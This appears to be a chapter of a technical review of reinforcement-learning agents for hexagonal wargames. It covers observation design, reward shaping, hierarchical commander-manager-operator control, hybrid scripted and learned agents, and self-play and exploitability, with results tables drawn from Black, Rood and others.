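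With 18 numbers for each map cell, the input has 450 numbers on a 5 by 5 map and 2,592 on a 12 by 12 map. The larger input is still modest for a modern network, but the number of positions the inputs can describe grows far faster than their size.

Leaving something out of the observation can be worse than including too much. Cannon and Goericke began with three grids, for the moving unit, the Blue units and the Red units, which were enough while the map stayed the same. To train one agent on five maps, each with the city in a different place, they had to add a fourth grid showing the city's location. With that grid, all five agents they trained played perfectly on four of the maps. Without it, the five maps would have looked identical at the start of a game, so an agent could not have learned which way to go.

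A developer can also give the agent more information than suits its purpose. Atlatl's observation includes the exact position and strength of every Red unit, which no commander has. An agent trained on it may play the game well but still misrepresent how an officer would act on incomplete reports. If the agent is supposed to act under the same uncertainty as a person, its observation should contain only what that person's sensors and subordinates could have reported.

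The way the map is stored can also affect how agents behave. Cannon and Goericke trained five agents with two Blue units attacking one Red unit from a single starting position, then moved the whole formation to other parts of the map. They used a convolutional network, which looks for the same local patterns across a grid, and added a layer that should have made position irrelevant. The agents attacked correctly when the formation started in an odd-numbered column but moved at random when it started in an even-numbered one. The probable cause is that a hexagonal map doesn't fit neatly into a rectangular array. To keep the neighbours consistent, the program offset alternate columns by one row, but the network's first layer advanced two rows at a time, so the same formation looked different after a sideways move of one hexagon.

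### A view centred on the unit

Black handled larger maps by building the observation around the unit about to move. The agent receives 18 grids of 7 by 7 cells, or 882 numbers, whatever the size of the map. That is about a third of what the full view requires on a 12 by 12 map.

The inner 5 by 5 cells show the two rings of hexagons around the unit in full detail. Black divides the rest of the map into 24 sectors of 15 degrees and gives each sector one edge cell. The program multiplies the value in each distant hexagon by a weight that falls with distance, adds up the results within each sector, and records the total in the edge cell, capped at 1.

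The printed weights, where *d* is the straight-line distance in hexagons, are as follows:

| Distance | Weight as printed |
|---|---|
| *d* ≤ 3 | 1 |
| 3 < *d* < 7 | 1 − 0.9 × (*d* − 3) ÷ 4 |
| 7 ≤ *d* < 100 | 0.1 − 0.9 × (*d* − 7) ÷ 93 |
| *d* ≥ 100 | 0.01 |

An enemy unit four hexagons away counts for 0.775 of its strength, and one six away for 0.325. The third line starts correctly at 0.1, but an error makes it fall below zero just after 17 hexagons and almost reach −0.8 before the fourth line jumps back to 0.01. Replacing its 0.9 with 0.09 would bring the weight smoothly down to 0.01, which is presumably what Black intended. The dissertation, the paper and the conference version by Black and Darken all print 0.9, but a caption in the dissertation describes the slope beyond seven hexagons as too gradual to see, which fits 0.09. The worked example in the text matches neither version. It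 gives a value of 0.7 for a full-strength unit ten hexagons away, while the formula gives about 0.07 as printed and 0.10 with the correction.

Anyone who wants to reproduce the method should therefore check the program. The results below do not depend heavily on whether it uses the printed formula, because opposite corners of a 12 by 12 map are only about 15 hexagons apart and the printed weight is still positive at that distance. But on a larger map, the printed formula would give distant enemies negative strength in the agent's observations.

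This compression loses information that could matter. Two full-strength enemies six hexagons away in the same sector produce the same value, 0.65, as one about four and a half hexagons away. A unit might wait for help in the first case and prepare to attack in the second. Black and Darken acknowledge the ambiguity but argue that the agent still has enough information for good short-term decisions.

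### The board-size experiment

To test the centred view, Black trained some agents with it and others with the full map, on square boards from 3 by 3 to 12 by 12. Each game had one city and no other special terrain. The number of units on each side ranged from half the board's length to its full length, so on a 10 by 10 board each side had between five and ten. If one side had fewer units, the city was on its half of the board.

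Each agent trained for 10 million steps against Pass-Agg, with a newly generated scenario in every game. Black then had each one play 100,000 more games against Pass-Agg on a board of the same size. For comparison, Pass-Agg and an agent that moved at random also played 100,000 games each as Blue. The table gives Blue's average scores for most board sizes.

| Board | Centred view | Full map | Pass-Agg | Random moves |
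|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 181 | 32 | 50 | −340 |
| 4 × 4 | 228 | −204 | 97 | −466 |
| 5 × 5 | 225 | −489 | 124 | −629 |
| 6 × 6 | 88 | −654 | 125 | −724 |
| 8 × 8 | −395 | −886 | 131 | −948 |
| 10 × 10 | −620 | −1,116 | 135 | −1,158 |
| 12 × 12 | −909 | −1,307 | 129 | −1,365 |

Pass-Agg scores above zero against itself, presumably because Blue moves first, so the agents should be compared with its score in the fourth column. The agent with the centred view scored well above Pass-Agg on boards up to 5 by 5 and below it on 6 by 6, and its score dropped sharply on larger boards. The agent with the full map never outscored Pass-Agg, even on nine hexagons, and did little better than random moves on the largest boards.

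Black and Darken had expected the full map to do at least as well as the centred view on small boards, where there is hardly anything to leave out. They suggest that the centred view helped because the moving unit is always in the middle, so what the agent learns in one corner of the map applies in another. The sizes of the observations support this. On a 5 by 5 board, the full map takes 450 numbers and the centred view takes 882. Most of the extra numbers are zeros for cells beyond the edge of the board. The centred view still scored more than 700 points higher there, so its advantage on small boards cannot have come from compression.

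Black and Darken attribute the collapse on large boards to the training budget, and expect that with more steps the agent would stay ahead of the script on larger maps. As the board grows, 10 million steps cover fewer games. A 3 by 3 game takes Blue at most 18 decisions, so the agent played at least 555,000 games on that board. A 12 by 12 game can take up to 288 decisions, so the agent may have played as few as 35,000 games there, even though it had far more to learn.

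The discount factor, which Black set at 0.93 on every board, may have hurt performance as much. If each unit's order counts as one step, as the set-up implies, then with four units a city two turns away is eight steps off and keeps 56% of its value. With twelve units, a city six turns away is 72 steps off and keeps about half of one per cent, so the agent has almost no incentive to move toward it. With a factor of 0.99, the city would keep 48%. Black tuned these settings on similar scenarios, though not for this experiment. Testing a higher factor on the large boards would show how much of the collapse came from using 0.93.

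The averages have standard errors of four points or less, but these errors measure only how much the result varies from game to game. Black seems to have trained one agent for each combination of view and board, and another training run could have turned out differently. In one of Cannon and Goericke's scenarios, two of five agents with identical settings settled on a poor tactic and never left it. The gaps between the two views are probably too wide for another training run to reverse, but the crossover at 6 by 6 is less certain.

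Black concluded that the dissertation's later chapters should limit the lowest-level agent to an area of about 5 by 5 hexagons and leave the rest of the map to a higher level of control.

### What the reward pays for

The agents in the board-size experiment did not train on the game score itself. At each step they received

R = max(ΔS, 0) × (C ÷ O) + B

ΔS is the change in the game score since the previous step, C is Blue's current total strength, and O is its starting strength. B is a bonus of 25 points when the game ends and zero before that.

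The first term rewards damaging Red and holding the city, and replaces any negative change with zero, so the agent never receives a penalty for being shot. Losses instead reduce every later reward through the second term. A side that started with 400 strength points and has 300 left gets 37.5 points for an attack that would have earned 50 at full strength.

This arrangement encourages an agent to attack. With direct penalties for losses, an untrained agent that loses most fights could easily learn to run away and never discover that some fights are worth having. But losses also matter less as the game goes on, because fewer later rewards are left to shrink, and on the last turn they don't reduce the reward at all. Black found that the final 25-point bonus discouraged units from stepping into enemy range at the end. The formula alone doesn't explain why, because as printed it adds the bonus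 whatever happens on the last turn.

The reward also gives the agent less incentive than the score does to recapture the city. In the score, Blue loses 24 points for each phase that Red controls the city, so recapturing it is worth 48. The reward counts that loss as zero, so in training recapture is worth at most 24, or half its value in the test.

Such gaps can change what an agent learns. Cannon and Goericke generally used a similar reward, but scaled it by the number of Blue units still alive instead of their total strength. In a scenario with three Blue units against two Red, some agents occasionally made a clumsy attack that left more of their units damaged. This lowered the final score but not the reward, because every unit survived, so the reward gave agents no reason to prefer a cleaner attack.

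#### Changing one number

Cannon and Goericke also showed how much depends on a single reward value. In a 20-turn game, two Blue infantry units faced one Red unit that stayed put and fired at anything next to it. The map had a city in the south-west, and in this version Blue earned points for it only while a unit was in it. They trained five agents with the city worth nothing, five with it worth 20 points a turn, and five with it worth 60.

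When the city was worth nothing, all five agents attacked Red with both units, destroyed it and then stood still for the rest of the game. When it was worth 60 points, all five went past Red without fighting and occupied the city. At 20 points, the best plan was to move both units up to Red at once. If Red shot the unit nearer the city, that unit left for the city while the undamaged one finished the fight. If Red shot the other, both stayed until Red was destroyed. Three agents found this plan. The other two went straight to the city and earned 180 points, while the better plan averaged 240. The training method explores less as it goes on, and after about 200,000 steps these two never tried anything different enough to find the better plan.

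In these results, the best tactic depends on how many points the city is worth per turn. Going straight to the city can earn ten turns of city points. Attacking first earns 100 points for destroying Red, plus six or eight turns of city points, depending on which unit Red shoots. On average, the two plans earn the same when the city is worth about 33 points a turn. The agent should attack first if the city is worth less than that and bypass Red if it is worth more. A commander could not tell from the number alone that the best tactic changes there.

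Whether the bypass is a mistake depends on what the city represents. If it is an airfield that Blue must seize before reinforcements land, bypassing an infantry unit may be right. If it is a road junction that supply convoys will use the next day, leaving an intact enemy beside it is a serious problem. The game ends after 20 turns, before the convoys arrive, so the agent's reward doesn't reflect this danger. A developer could add a penalty for enemy units left near the objective, extend the game, or give no reward for the city until Red is destroyed, but each change would have its own side effects.

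Cannon and Goericke's test takes little effort to repeat. A developer can train several agents in a small scenario with the main reward values set low, medium and high, then show the recorded games to the officers who will use the agent. Atlatl can replay games in a web browser. An officer can object to a unit walking past the enemy without understanding the reward formula, and the developer can then change the value before starting a long training run.

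## Controlling many units with hierarchies and mixed methods

On the larger boards in Black's board-size experiment, a single network that moved up to twelve units performed far worse than a simple script. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an upper level sets goals for groups of units, and a lower level works out the moves that achieve them. Military staffs divide their work in much the same way, and an officer can check a goal drawn on a map more easily than a network's reasons for a single move.

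### Goals that last many steps

An option lets an agent pursue a goal over many steps. In the standard form, which Richard Sutton and two colleagues introduced in 1999, an option consists of the situations in which the agent may choose it, a policy for carrying it out, and a rule for when it ends. For example, the option "seize the town" might be available to any company within ten hexagons of the town. Its policy would cover advancing and firing, and it would end when the company entered the town or lost half its strength.

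If the agent chooses option *o* in state *s*, and the option runs for *k* steps before ending in state *s′*, the value of that choice is

Q(s, o) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) ]

The first terms are the rewards collected along the way, and the last is the value of the best option *o′* available afterwards. The agent therefore learns one value for the whole advance on the town instead of a separate value for every move.

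*Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black's dissertation, reproduces Sutton's illustration of how options speed up planning. A planner computes the value of each cell in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways by passing over the grid repeatedly. If the planner considers only one-cell moves, information about the goal's value spreads one cell per pass, and after two passes most cells still have their arbitrary starting values. If it can also choose options that walk to a hallway, the information spreads one room per pass and reaches the whole grid in two passes.

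However, an agent that can choose only among options cannot produce every possible sequence of moves, so it may be unable to find the best plan. For example, if an upper level must give three units one shared area to fight in, it cannot assign one unit to hold a city in the west while the other two chase an enemy in the east. More training will only find the best plan that uses shared areas. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton had this problem in a 1992 maze experiment. Their upper levels treated blocks of cells as single places, and in one part of the maze the agent learned to go north when it should have gone south.

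### Commander, manager and operator

Black's design has three levels. On a map of 20 by 20 hexagons, each commander has three managers, and each manager has three operators, which are the units on the board. Commanders and managers exist only in the software.

| Level | What it sees | What it chooses | When it chooses again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | the whole map, condensed to 5 × 5 cells | one of nine operating areas, each 10 × 10 hexagons | every 40 phases |
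| Manager | its operating area, condensed to 5 × 5 cells | one of nine objective areas, each 5 × 5 hexagons | when all its surviving units are in the area |
| Operator | a view centred on the unit, with everything outside the objective area blanked out | one of seven moves or attacks | every Blue turn |

The same pattern can extend to higher levels. For a 40 by 40 map, Black would add a level that assigns areas of 20 by 20.

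The upper levels have far fewer decisions to learn from. In an 80-phase game, Blue has 40 phases, so a single network controlling 27 units could issue up to 1,080 orders before the final score. Three commanders make only six choices between them, each picking one of nine areas at the start and again at half-time. That gives 531,441 possible sequences of choices, compared with 7¹⁰⁸⁰ possible sequences of orders. But the same six choices can lead to very different scores, depending on how well the managers and operators carry them out.

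### Training several learners at once

When several agents learn together, each one's environment keeps changing because the others are changing too, which researchers call non-stationarity. For example, a manager agent might order a platoon to take a bridge early in training, before the platoon has learned how. When the platoon fails, the manager learns to avoid such orders, and it may no longer give them by the time the platoon can carry them out.

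Feudal reinforcement learning, which Dayan and Hinton introduced, addresses part of this problem through the way it assigns rewards. *Room Clearance with Feudal Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper, describes the principle, called reward hiding. Only the commander at the top receives the reward from the game, and every lower level is rewarded for carrying out its orders. A platoon ordered to take a bridge is rewarded for taking it even if the bridge was the wrong objective, so the platoon can become competent while the level above it is still making poor choices.

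Another difficulty is deciding which units deserve credit for a result. In the rules used by *Playing Hex and Counter Wargames using Reinforcement Learning and Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacking units add their strengths together, and the weaker side loses its strongest unit. If units with strengths of 3, 3 and 4 attack a defender with a strength of 9, the attack succeeds only because all three take part. A reward shared equally among all units would also go to a unit that took no part in the attack. QMIX, a common method for training teams, gives each agent its own estimate of the value of its actions and trains another network to combine these estimates into one value for the team.

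Developers can also train one level at a time, starting at the bottom, and freeze each level before training the next. Another method changes the recorded orders to match what the units did. If an upper level told a unit to reach hexagon A and the unit reached hexagon B, the program records the order as "go to B". The upper level then learns as if its subordinates were already reliable. In the maze and simulated-robot tests that Black reviews, agents trained this way with three levels did better than those with two, and both did better than an agent with one.

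Even so, *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026) notes that training in levels is often unstable and needs more experience than training a single policy. Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues (2025) point out that most hierarchical systems either stop at two levels or require centralised training. Their framework treats each level as the environment for the level above it, so a developer can stack as many levels as the problem needs.

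### Rood's managers and workers

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning Through Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchy* (Rood, 2022) tests the feudal method in Atlatl. A manager saw the whole board and gave each worker a hexagon as its goal. Each worker saw only the 5-by-5 area of hexagons around it. Rood ran five scenarios: two units against one, three against two, six against four, twelve against six, and a maze with three cities.

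The hierarchy showed no sign of learning in any of them, and it did worse than both a rule-based agent and an ordinary learning agent. Rood attributed this to the workers, which did not respond predictably to the manager's goals. If a worker sent east goes east one time and north the next, the manager cannot learn the value of that order. The size of the battle cannot fully explain the failure, because ordinary agents in Atlatl have learned to win with two units against one.

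The workers' narrow view was probably part of the problem. Their reward levelled off at about 20 points with the 5 by 5 window, compared with 140 when they could see the whole board. Rood had a good reason to want the window, since a worker trained on the whole board needs retraining for every new map size.

Black's agents also had a local view, and it helped them. The main difference from Rood's is a ring of cells around the 5 by 5 centre that summarises the rest of the map. An enemy three hexagons away was outside Rood's window, but it appears as a number in Black's ring. Both views were centred on the moving unit, so centring alone cannot explain Black's good results. In an early trial on a 10 by 10 board with random starting positions, Black and Darken compared three local views, and agents using the one with the weighted ring learned best.

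The choice of scenarios may also have affected the results. In another early trial, every game began from the same position, and the agent with the full map scored 1,096, the agent with the local view 1,071, and the script 814. When the start never changes, a network can learn that one battle from the full map, so the local view adds little. Black's later comparison generated a new scenario for every game, so the agents had to learn behaviour that carried over to new scenarios. If Rood's workers replayed the same starting positions, that would have favoured the full map.

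### Choosing among ready-made behaviours

Black and Darken's multi-model agent chooses among several complete behaviours, some scripted and some learned, without a manager. Each time a unit has to act, a separate network for each behaviour predicts the final score if Blue followed that behaviour for the rest of the game. The agent takes one action from the behaviour with the highest prediction, then repeats the comparison for the next unit.

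In Black's dissertation, the full version chooses among eight behaviours. Four are scripts: Pass-Agg, a version of it that always attacks, another that always defends, and Burt-Plus, which shoots at the weakest target and takes friendly positions into account. The other four are learned agents. One was trained with a reward close to the game score, one was rewarded for keeping units together and massing their attacks, one for causing damage regardless of losses, and one for occupying cities.

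Black generated six million positions for each behaviour, labelled them with the final scores, and used four million to train each prediction network. The predictions were wrong by 65 to 80 points on average, and they were about half as accurate in the first third of a game as in the last. Black then ran 100,000 games of each agent against Pass-Agg, on 5 by 5 boards with two to four units a side and ten phases.

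| Agent playing Blue | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Burt-Plus, the best single behaviour | 80.3 |
| Pass-Agg | 69.0 |
| Best learned behaviour | 21.8 |
| Worst learned behaviour (occupying cities) | −103.3 |
| Multi-model, three scripts | 82.8 |
| Multi-model, four scripts | 93.8 |
| Multi-model, four scripts and two learned | 125.5 |
| Multi-model, four scripts and four learned | 130.5 |

The largest multi-model beat Burt-Plus by 50 points, or half the strength of one fresh unit, in games where scores ranged from −640 to 640. Expressed as a percentage, the margin is 62.6%, which makes the gain look larger than it was because scores can be negative and the zero point means little.

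Adding two learned agents raised the score by 32 points even though they lost to every script, presumably because they were good in a few situations and the predictions identified those situations. Adding the two narrowest specialists raised it by another five points, a gain that Black's test could not distinguish from chance. The largest agent used learned behaviours for about a quarter of its actions.

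If the predictions were exact, switching behaviours could never lower the expected score, because the agent would always have an option at least as good as the behaviour it had just followed. With imperfect predictions, the agent tends to pick behaviours whose scores the networks have overestimated, and the networks' average error here was larger than the 50 points gained. The predictions also assume that Red will keep playing Pass-Agg, so they would be unreliable against an officer who plays differently.

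A similar design has worked for a single aircraft. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between agents flying simulated F-16s, Lockheed Martin's agent had three learned policies. One tried to get behind the opponent, one took risky shots, and one stayed cautious. A separate network selected a policy ten times a second, and the selected policy steered the aircraft fifty times a second. The developers trained the three policies separately, then froze them and trained the selecting network. The agent finished second and beat an Air Force weapons instructor.

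### A learned manager with scripted units

Black and Darken's hybrid agent, described in a paper posted in November 2025, combines a trained manager with scripted units. The manager directs three units by choosing one of 49 objective areas, each made up of a central hexagon and the two rings around it, 19 hexagons in all. A unit outside the area moves towards it, stopping to shoot at any enemy in range. Inside the area, it follows Pass-Agg and ignores everything beyond the boundary. The manager chooses a new area once all its surviving units have arrived.

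The games used 10 by 10 boards with six or nine units a side, so Blue had two or three managers. Each game had one or two cities and 40 phases. Each manager trained on much the same reward as the agents in the board-size experiment, with a penalty of 25 points for choosing the same area as another manager.

Black and Darken trained five managers for 10 million steps each against Pass-Agg. Each manager was trained and tested on its own set of ten randomly generated starting positions. For comparison, they trained agents that gave orders to individual units and saw the full map. Each score in the table is an average over 100,000 games against Pass-Agg.

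| Set of starting positions | Pass-Agg | Learned orders to each unit | Learned manager, scripted units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −572 | 692 |
| 2 | −64 | −366 | 671 |
| 3 | 162 | −334 | 580 |
| 4 | −117 | −693 | 13 |
| 5 | 263 | −1,051 | 493 |
| Average | 45 | −603 | 490 |

The paper reports an overall average of −0.9 for Pass-Agg, but Pass-Agg's five results average 45. With either figure, the hybrid agent won by more than 440 points on average. It beat the script on all five sets, though its gain on the fourth was only 130 points.

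The manager probably learned so much more partly because both kinds of agent used the discount factor of 0.93 from the board-size experiment, which suits an agent that makes few decisions. If nine units need six turns to reach a city, the agent that commands individual units must make 54 decisions to get them there, which discounts the city to 2% of its value. Three managers can send all nine units there with one decision each, so the city keeps 80% of its value, provided the software applies the factor once per decision, as the standard version of this learning method does.

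Both agents trained for 10 million steps, but they did not get equal practice. An agent that orders nine units makes up to 180 decisions in a 40-phase game, so 10 million decisions may cover as few as 56,000 games. A manager decides only when its units arrive, so the same number of decisions covers many more games, and the manager probably used more of the simulated battles that the sponsor pays for. Black and Darken also gave the unit-level agent the full map, although the centred view had done much better in the board-size experiment.

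The most important limit is that the manager was tested on positions it had trained on. Pass-Agg has no memory and gains nothing from seeing a position twice. Black's 2024 dissertation, which covers the same experiment, reports that the manager did not generalise when every game began from a new position. All five managers were still improving when training stopped, so more training might have helped. A staff that replays one approved scenario could use an agent like this, but it should not expect the same result after moving the enemy's starting line.

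### Why the full hierarchy lost

The last experiment in Black's dissertation combined all the parts. Each of the three levels had a multi-model agent that chose among scripted and learned behaviours, eleven for operators, twelve for managers and seven for commanders. Each game used a 20 by 20 board, with 9 to 27 units a side and a new starting position. Over 10,000 games against Pass-Agg, the full hierarchy averaged a score of −949 as Blue. Pass-Agg, playing Blue without any hierarchy, averaged 94.

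Black also tried other combinations, and they show where most of the points went. In the table, the "balanced" script heads for unoccupied cities, then for cities held by Red, then for the nearest enemy. The "city" script for commanders and managers leaves out the last step. The "city" script for operators goes straight to the nearest city and shoots at anything next to it.

| Commander | Manager | Operators | Mean score |
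|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | Pass-Agg | 94 |
| city script | city script | city script | −9 |
| balanced script | balanced script | Pass-Agg | −152 |
| balanced script | multi-model | Pass-Agg | −278 |
| balanced script | balanced script | multi-model | −921 |
| balanced script | multi-model | multi-model | −916 |
| multi-model | multi-model | multi-model | −949 |
| balanced script | city script | best learned operator | −1,699 |

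Putting Pass-Agg under scripted commanders and managers lowered the score by 246 points. That combination had no learned components, so the areas themselves must have caused some of the drop, perhaps by splitting the force or sending units to the wrong place. Replacing the scripted manager with the multi-model lowered the score by another 126 points, and replacing Pass-Agg with the multi-model operator lowered it by 769. Once the operators were multi-models, changing the levels above them made almost no difference.

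The best learned operator had done well on its own, averaging 144 points on separate 5 by 5 boards, compared with 113 for Pass-Agg. Inside the hierarchy, it produced the worst result in the table. Black suggests that the training scenarios did not represent what the operators would meet in the larger game. One likely difference is that no enemy can come from outside a training board, whereas in the full game an enemy can shoot from one hexagon beyond the objective area, where the operator cannot see it.

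To train the managers on new positions every time, Black cut their choices from 49 areas to nine and condensed their view from 7 by 7 cells to 5 by 5, which took away much of their control over where units went. On random 10 by 10 boards, the best learned manager scored 53, while the two best scripted managers scored 167 and 195. The learned managers had also trained only with Pass-Agg operators, so in the full hierarchy they commanded subordinates they had never worked with. Those subordinates were unpredictable to them during the test, much as Rood's workers had been during training.

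Choosing between commander behaviours was even harder. The networks that predicted their scores were wrong by 408 to 690 points on average, compared with 19 to 67 for operators. The mean scores of the seven commander behaviours ranged from −391 to −1,066, so errors that large could easily hide which one was best.

Black offers further reasons for the failure. A poor choice by a commander puts its managers in unusual positions, where they also choose badly. Black had tuned each part separately and did not retune them after joining them. The experiment also made the task harder in several ways at once, with a larger board, more units and starting positions that never repeated.

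Black's final comparison left out one promising combination, a learned commander over scripted managers and Pass-Agg operators. In an earlier trial with scripted subordinates, the three learned commanders scored between −391 and −554, and the four scripted ones between −784 and −1,066. The hybrid agent, where learning at the top and scripts at the bottom worked, also gives the idea some support. However, scores from the two tests should not be compared directly, because what appears to be the same combination of three scripts scored −792 in the earlier trial and −152 in the final one.

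Replacing one level of a hierarchy at a time is an easy way to find out which level is failing. A sponsor can ask a supplier for a table of these results, with a plain script in the first row.

### Larger games and Chinese wargame agents

Hierarchies have done better elsewhere, though few reports give enough detail for a comparison with Black's. Black's review describes an agent for *King of Glory*, a mobile game between two teams of five heroes. Its upper level learned broad strategies, such as attacking or moving, by imitating recorded play, and its lower level learned detailed actions by reinforcement learning. The agent won every game against the easy built-in opponent, while an agent without the upper level won 22%. However, each team had far fewer than 27 units, and the easy opponent was not a demanding test.

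The closest match to Black's problem in that review is a two-level agent for a hexagonal wargame, built by a team led by Wang. The upper level assigns tasks to units and learns co-operation through QMIX, and the lower level plans routes and carries out the tasks. The team started with a rule-based lower level so that tasks were carried out reliably from the start, then trained the two levels in turn, freezing one while the other learned. The finished agent beat both a rule-based player and an ordinary learning agent. Black does not report how many units it commanded or how often it won.

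Researchers in China often use written plans to reduce what an agent has to learn. *Research on Learnable Wargame Agent Driven by Battle Scheme* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from a battle scheme, a plan that divides the operation into phases. A finite-state machine, a program that moves between a fixed set of stages, keeps track of the current phase and limits the agent's choices to those the scheme allows. A neural network makes the key decisions, such as where to place pieces and how they should co-operate. It learns first by imitation and then by reinforcement. The scheme does the same job as Black's commander, but people write it. This makes the agent easier to train and check, but the agent cannot find a plan outside the scheme.

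Yu, Yuan and Yao (2025), in *Multi-level agent architecture for war games*, also argue for several levels because they think an agent built with a single technique struggles to combine broad changes of strategy with fine control of individual actions.

Researchers have begun to use language models for the upper levels of these hierarchies. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply them to wargame decisions in the Chinese journal *Acta Automatica Sinica*. In *Dynamic Task Planning for Wargaming Based on Large Language Models*, Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) put the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 at the centre of a hierarchy that also includes smaller models. The system draws up an overall plan, then evaluates and updates its tasks as the game goes on. According to the abstract, it plans well and follows instructions, but the abstract gives no number of units, opponent or win rate, so a buyer cannot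 tell from it whether the system would beat a script.

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* tests a hierarchy in which a language model sets the strategy at a slow pace and previously trained reinforcement-learning policies carry it out quickly. The combination clearly beat reinforcement learning without a hierarchy and performed about as well as behaviour trees, which are scripts arranged as branching decisions. In a study with players, 60% picked it as the agent most like a competent human opponent.

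People still have to define the levels of a hierarchy. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) notes that existing hierarchies for strategy games rely heavily on human expertise and cannot find a good division themselves, so they adapt poorly when the situation changes. In Black's design, a person fixed each group at three units fighting in a 5 by 5 square, so the agent cannot regroup them when a battle needs five units in one place and one in another.

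## Training against an opponent that also learns

Black trained and tested the agents against the same script, Pass-Agg. The results show whether an agent can beat Pass-Agg, but give little indication of how it would do against an officer. A developer who wants an agent that can cope with other opponents has to train it against a pool of scripts, copies of itself, or a league of opponents that are also learning.

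### What an agent learns from scripts

Suppose Blue has to cross a river at either a bridge or a ford, and Red has one reserve to place at one of them. Neither side sees the other's choice until it is too late to change. The table gives Blue's chance of getting across, using invented numbers.

| | Red guards the bridge | Red guards the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Blue goes to the bridge | 30% | 90% |
| Blue goes to the ford | 60% | 20% |

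If a scripted Red always guards the bridge, a Blue agent learns to go to the ford and gets across 60% of the time. Longer training reinforces the habit, because the ford scores higher than the bridge in every batch of games. If an officer then takes over Red, notices the habit and moves the reserve to the ford, Blue's success rate falls to 20%.

An agent trained against a pool of scripts can still learn to make the same choice in every game. Suppose Blue meets one of ten scripts at random, nine of which guard the bridge. The bridge now works 36% of the time and the ford 56%, so the agent still goes to the ford in every game. A varied pool does teach an agent to respond to what it can see, such as a reserve that starts moving early, and stops it from relying on one script's quirks. But the result depends on the mix of scripts the developer chose. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in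 *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, point out that a developer can directly maximise an agent's score only against a known opponent or a known mix of opponents, and that working out the right mix may be impossible.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

The best response to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against it. If Red always guards the bridge, Blue's best response is to go to the ford. Red's best response is then to guard the ford, Blue's is to switch to the bridge, and the cycle continues because no pair of fixed choices is stable.

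A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its policy alone. At equilibrium in the river example, both sides choose at random, with Red guarding the bridge 70% of the time and Blue going there 40% of the time. Against that Red, Blue succeeds 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 90% = 48% of the time at the bridge and 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48% of the time at the ford. Blue's mix also gives it a 48% chance of success wherever Red puts the reserve.

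This makes Blue's mix safe against any Red, including one that has read Blue's program and knows the odds. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, so Red does best for itself by doing the most harm to Blue, and the calculation already allows for that.

An equilibrium opponent is hard to beat but may not punish a trainee's bad habits. If a Blue officer goes to the ford every time, the officer still gets across in 48% of games against an equilibrium Red. A Red that adapted to this habit would guard the ford and cut the figure to 20%.

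Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this guarantee. Rudolph and colleagues define it for two players as

exploitability = [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ] ÷ 2

Here J is player 1's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the agent's policies for the two sides, and the policies marked with a prime are an opponent's strongest possible replies to them. The formula gives the average score of a perfect opponent who plays each side half the time. An agent that always goes to the ford as Blue and always guards the bridge as Red has an exploitability of (60 − 20) ÷ 2, or 20 percentage points. Exploitability is zero at equilibrium. The perfect opponent knows the agent's policy but can't see through the fog of war. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) explains that in poker this opponent would know how a player behaves with every possible hand,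 but not which hand the player holds.

The guarantee no longer holds when there are more than two sides, or when the sides share some interests. In a three-sided war, even if no side can gain by changing its plan alone, two of them can change their plans together and ruin the third. If two allied companies have to meet at either a bridge or a ford, both going to the bridge is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the ford. An agent that has learned one of these will wait alone if its partner has learned the other.

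### Why self-play can go in circles

Self-play, in which an agent practises against itself, can go in circles, so it may not remove the need to choose opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that favours rock trains against a copy that also favours rock, so it moves towards paper. Once both play paper, training moves them to scissors, and then back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, so a chart of wins against the previous version shows steady progress even though the agent is repeating the same three strategies. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, always playing rock has an exploitability (the best opponent's average score against it) of 1, the worst possible. Playing rock half the time and the others a quarter each lowers this to 0.25, and playing each a third of the time lowers it to zero.

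Learning algorithms seldom switch straight from one pure strategy to another, but Rudolph and colleagues note that ordinary self-play in such games still generally cycles, diverges or becomes chaotic instead of settling at the equilibrium.

One remedy, fictitious play, trains each new version against a mix of all the earlier ones. If the first version plays rock and the second plays paper, the best reply to the mix is paper again, because scissors loses to the old rock player and only breaks even overall. The cycle slows down, and the average of all the versions approaches equal parts rock, paper and scissors. Double oracle also keeps the earlier versions, but it works out the equilibrium of a small game in which each side picks one of them, then trains the next version against the equilibrium mix.

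Both methods have guarantees in two-sided zero-sum games, but each new version needs its own training run. The safe policy is the mix of versions, not the newest one, so the finished player has to pick a version at random at the start of each game.

### A league of opponents

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, extended fictitious play to a group of agents with different jobs. DeepMind (2019) compared them to friends who help a player improve by practising one particular strategy, when they could have played simply to win. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes who trained against whom:

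| Agent | Opponents in training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | itself and all past versions in the league | to beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | the main agents | to find the main agents' weaknesses |
| League exploiter | all past versions in the league | to find weaknesses in the whole league |

Each agent periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. An exploiter may then restart from a network that imitates human players, so that it looks for a new weakness instead of refining its attack on the old one. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

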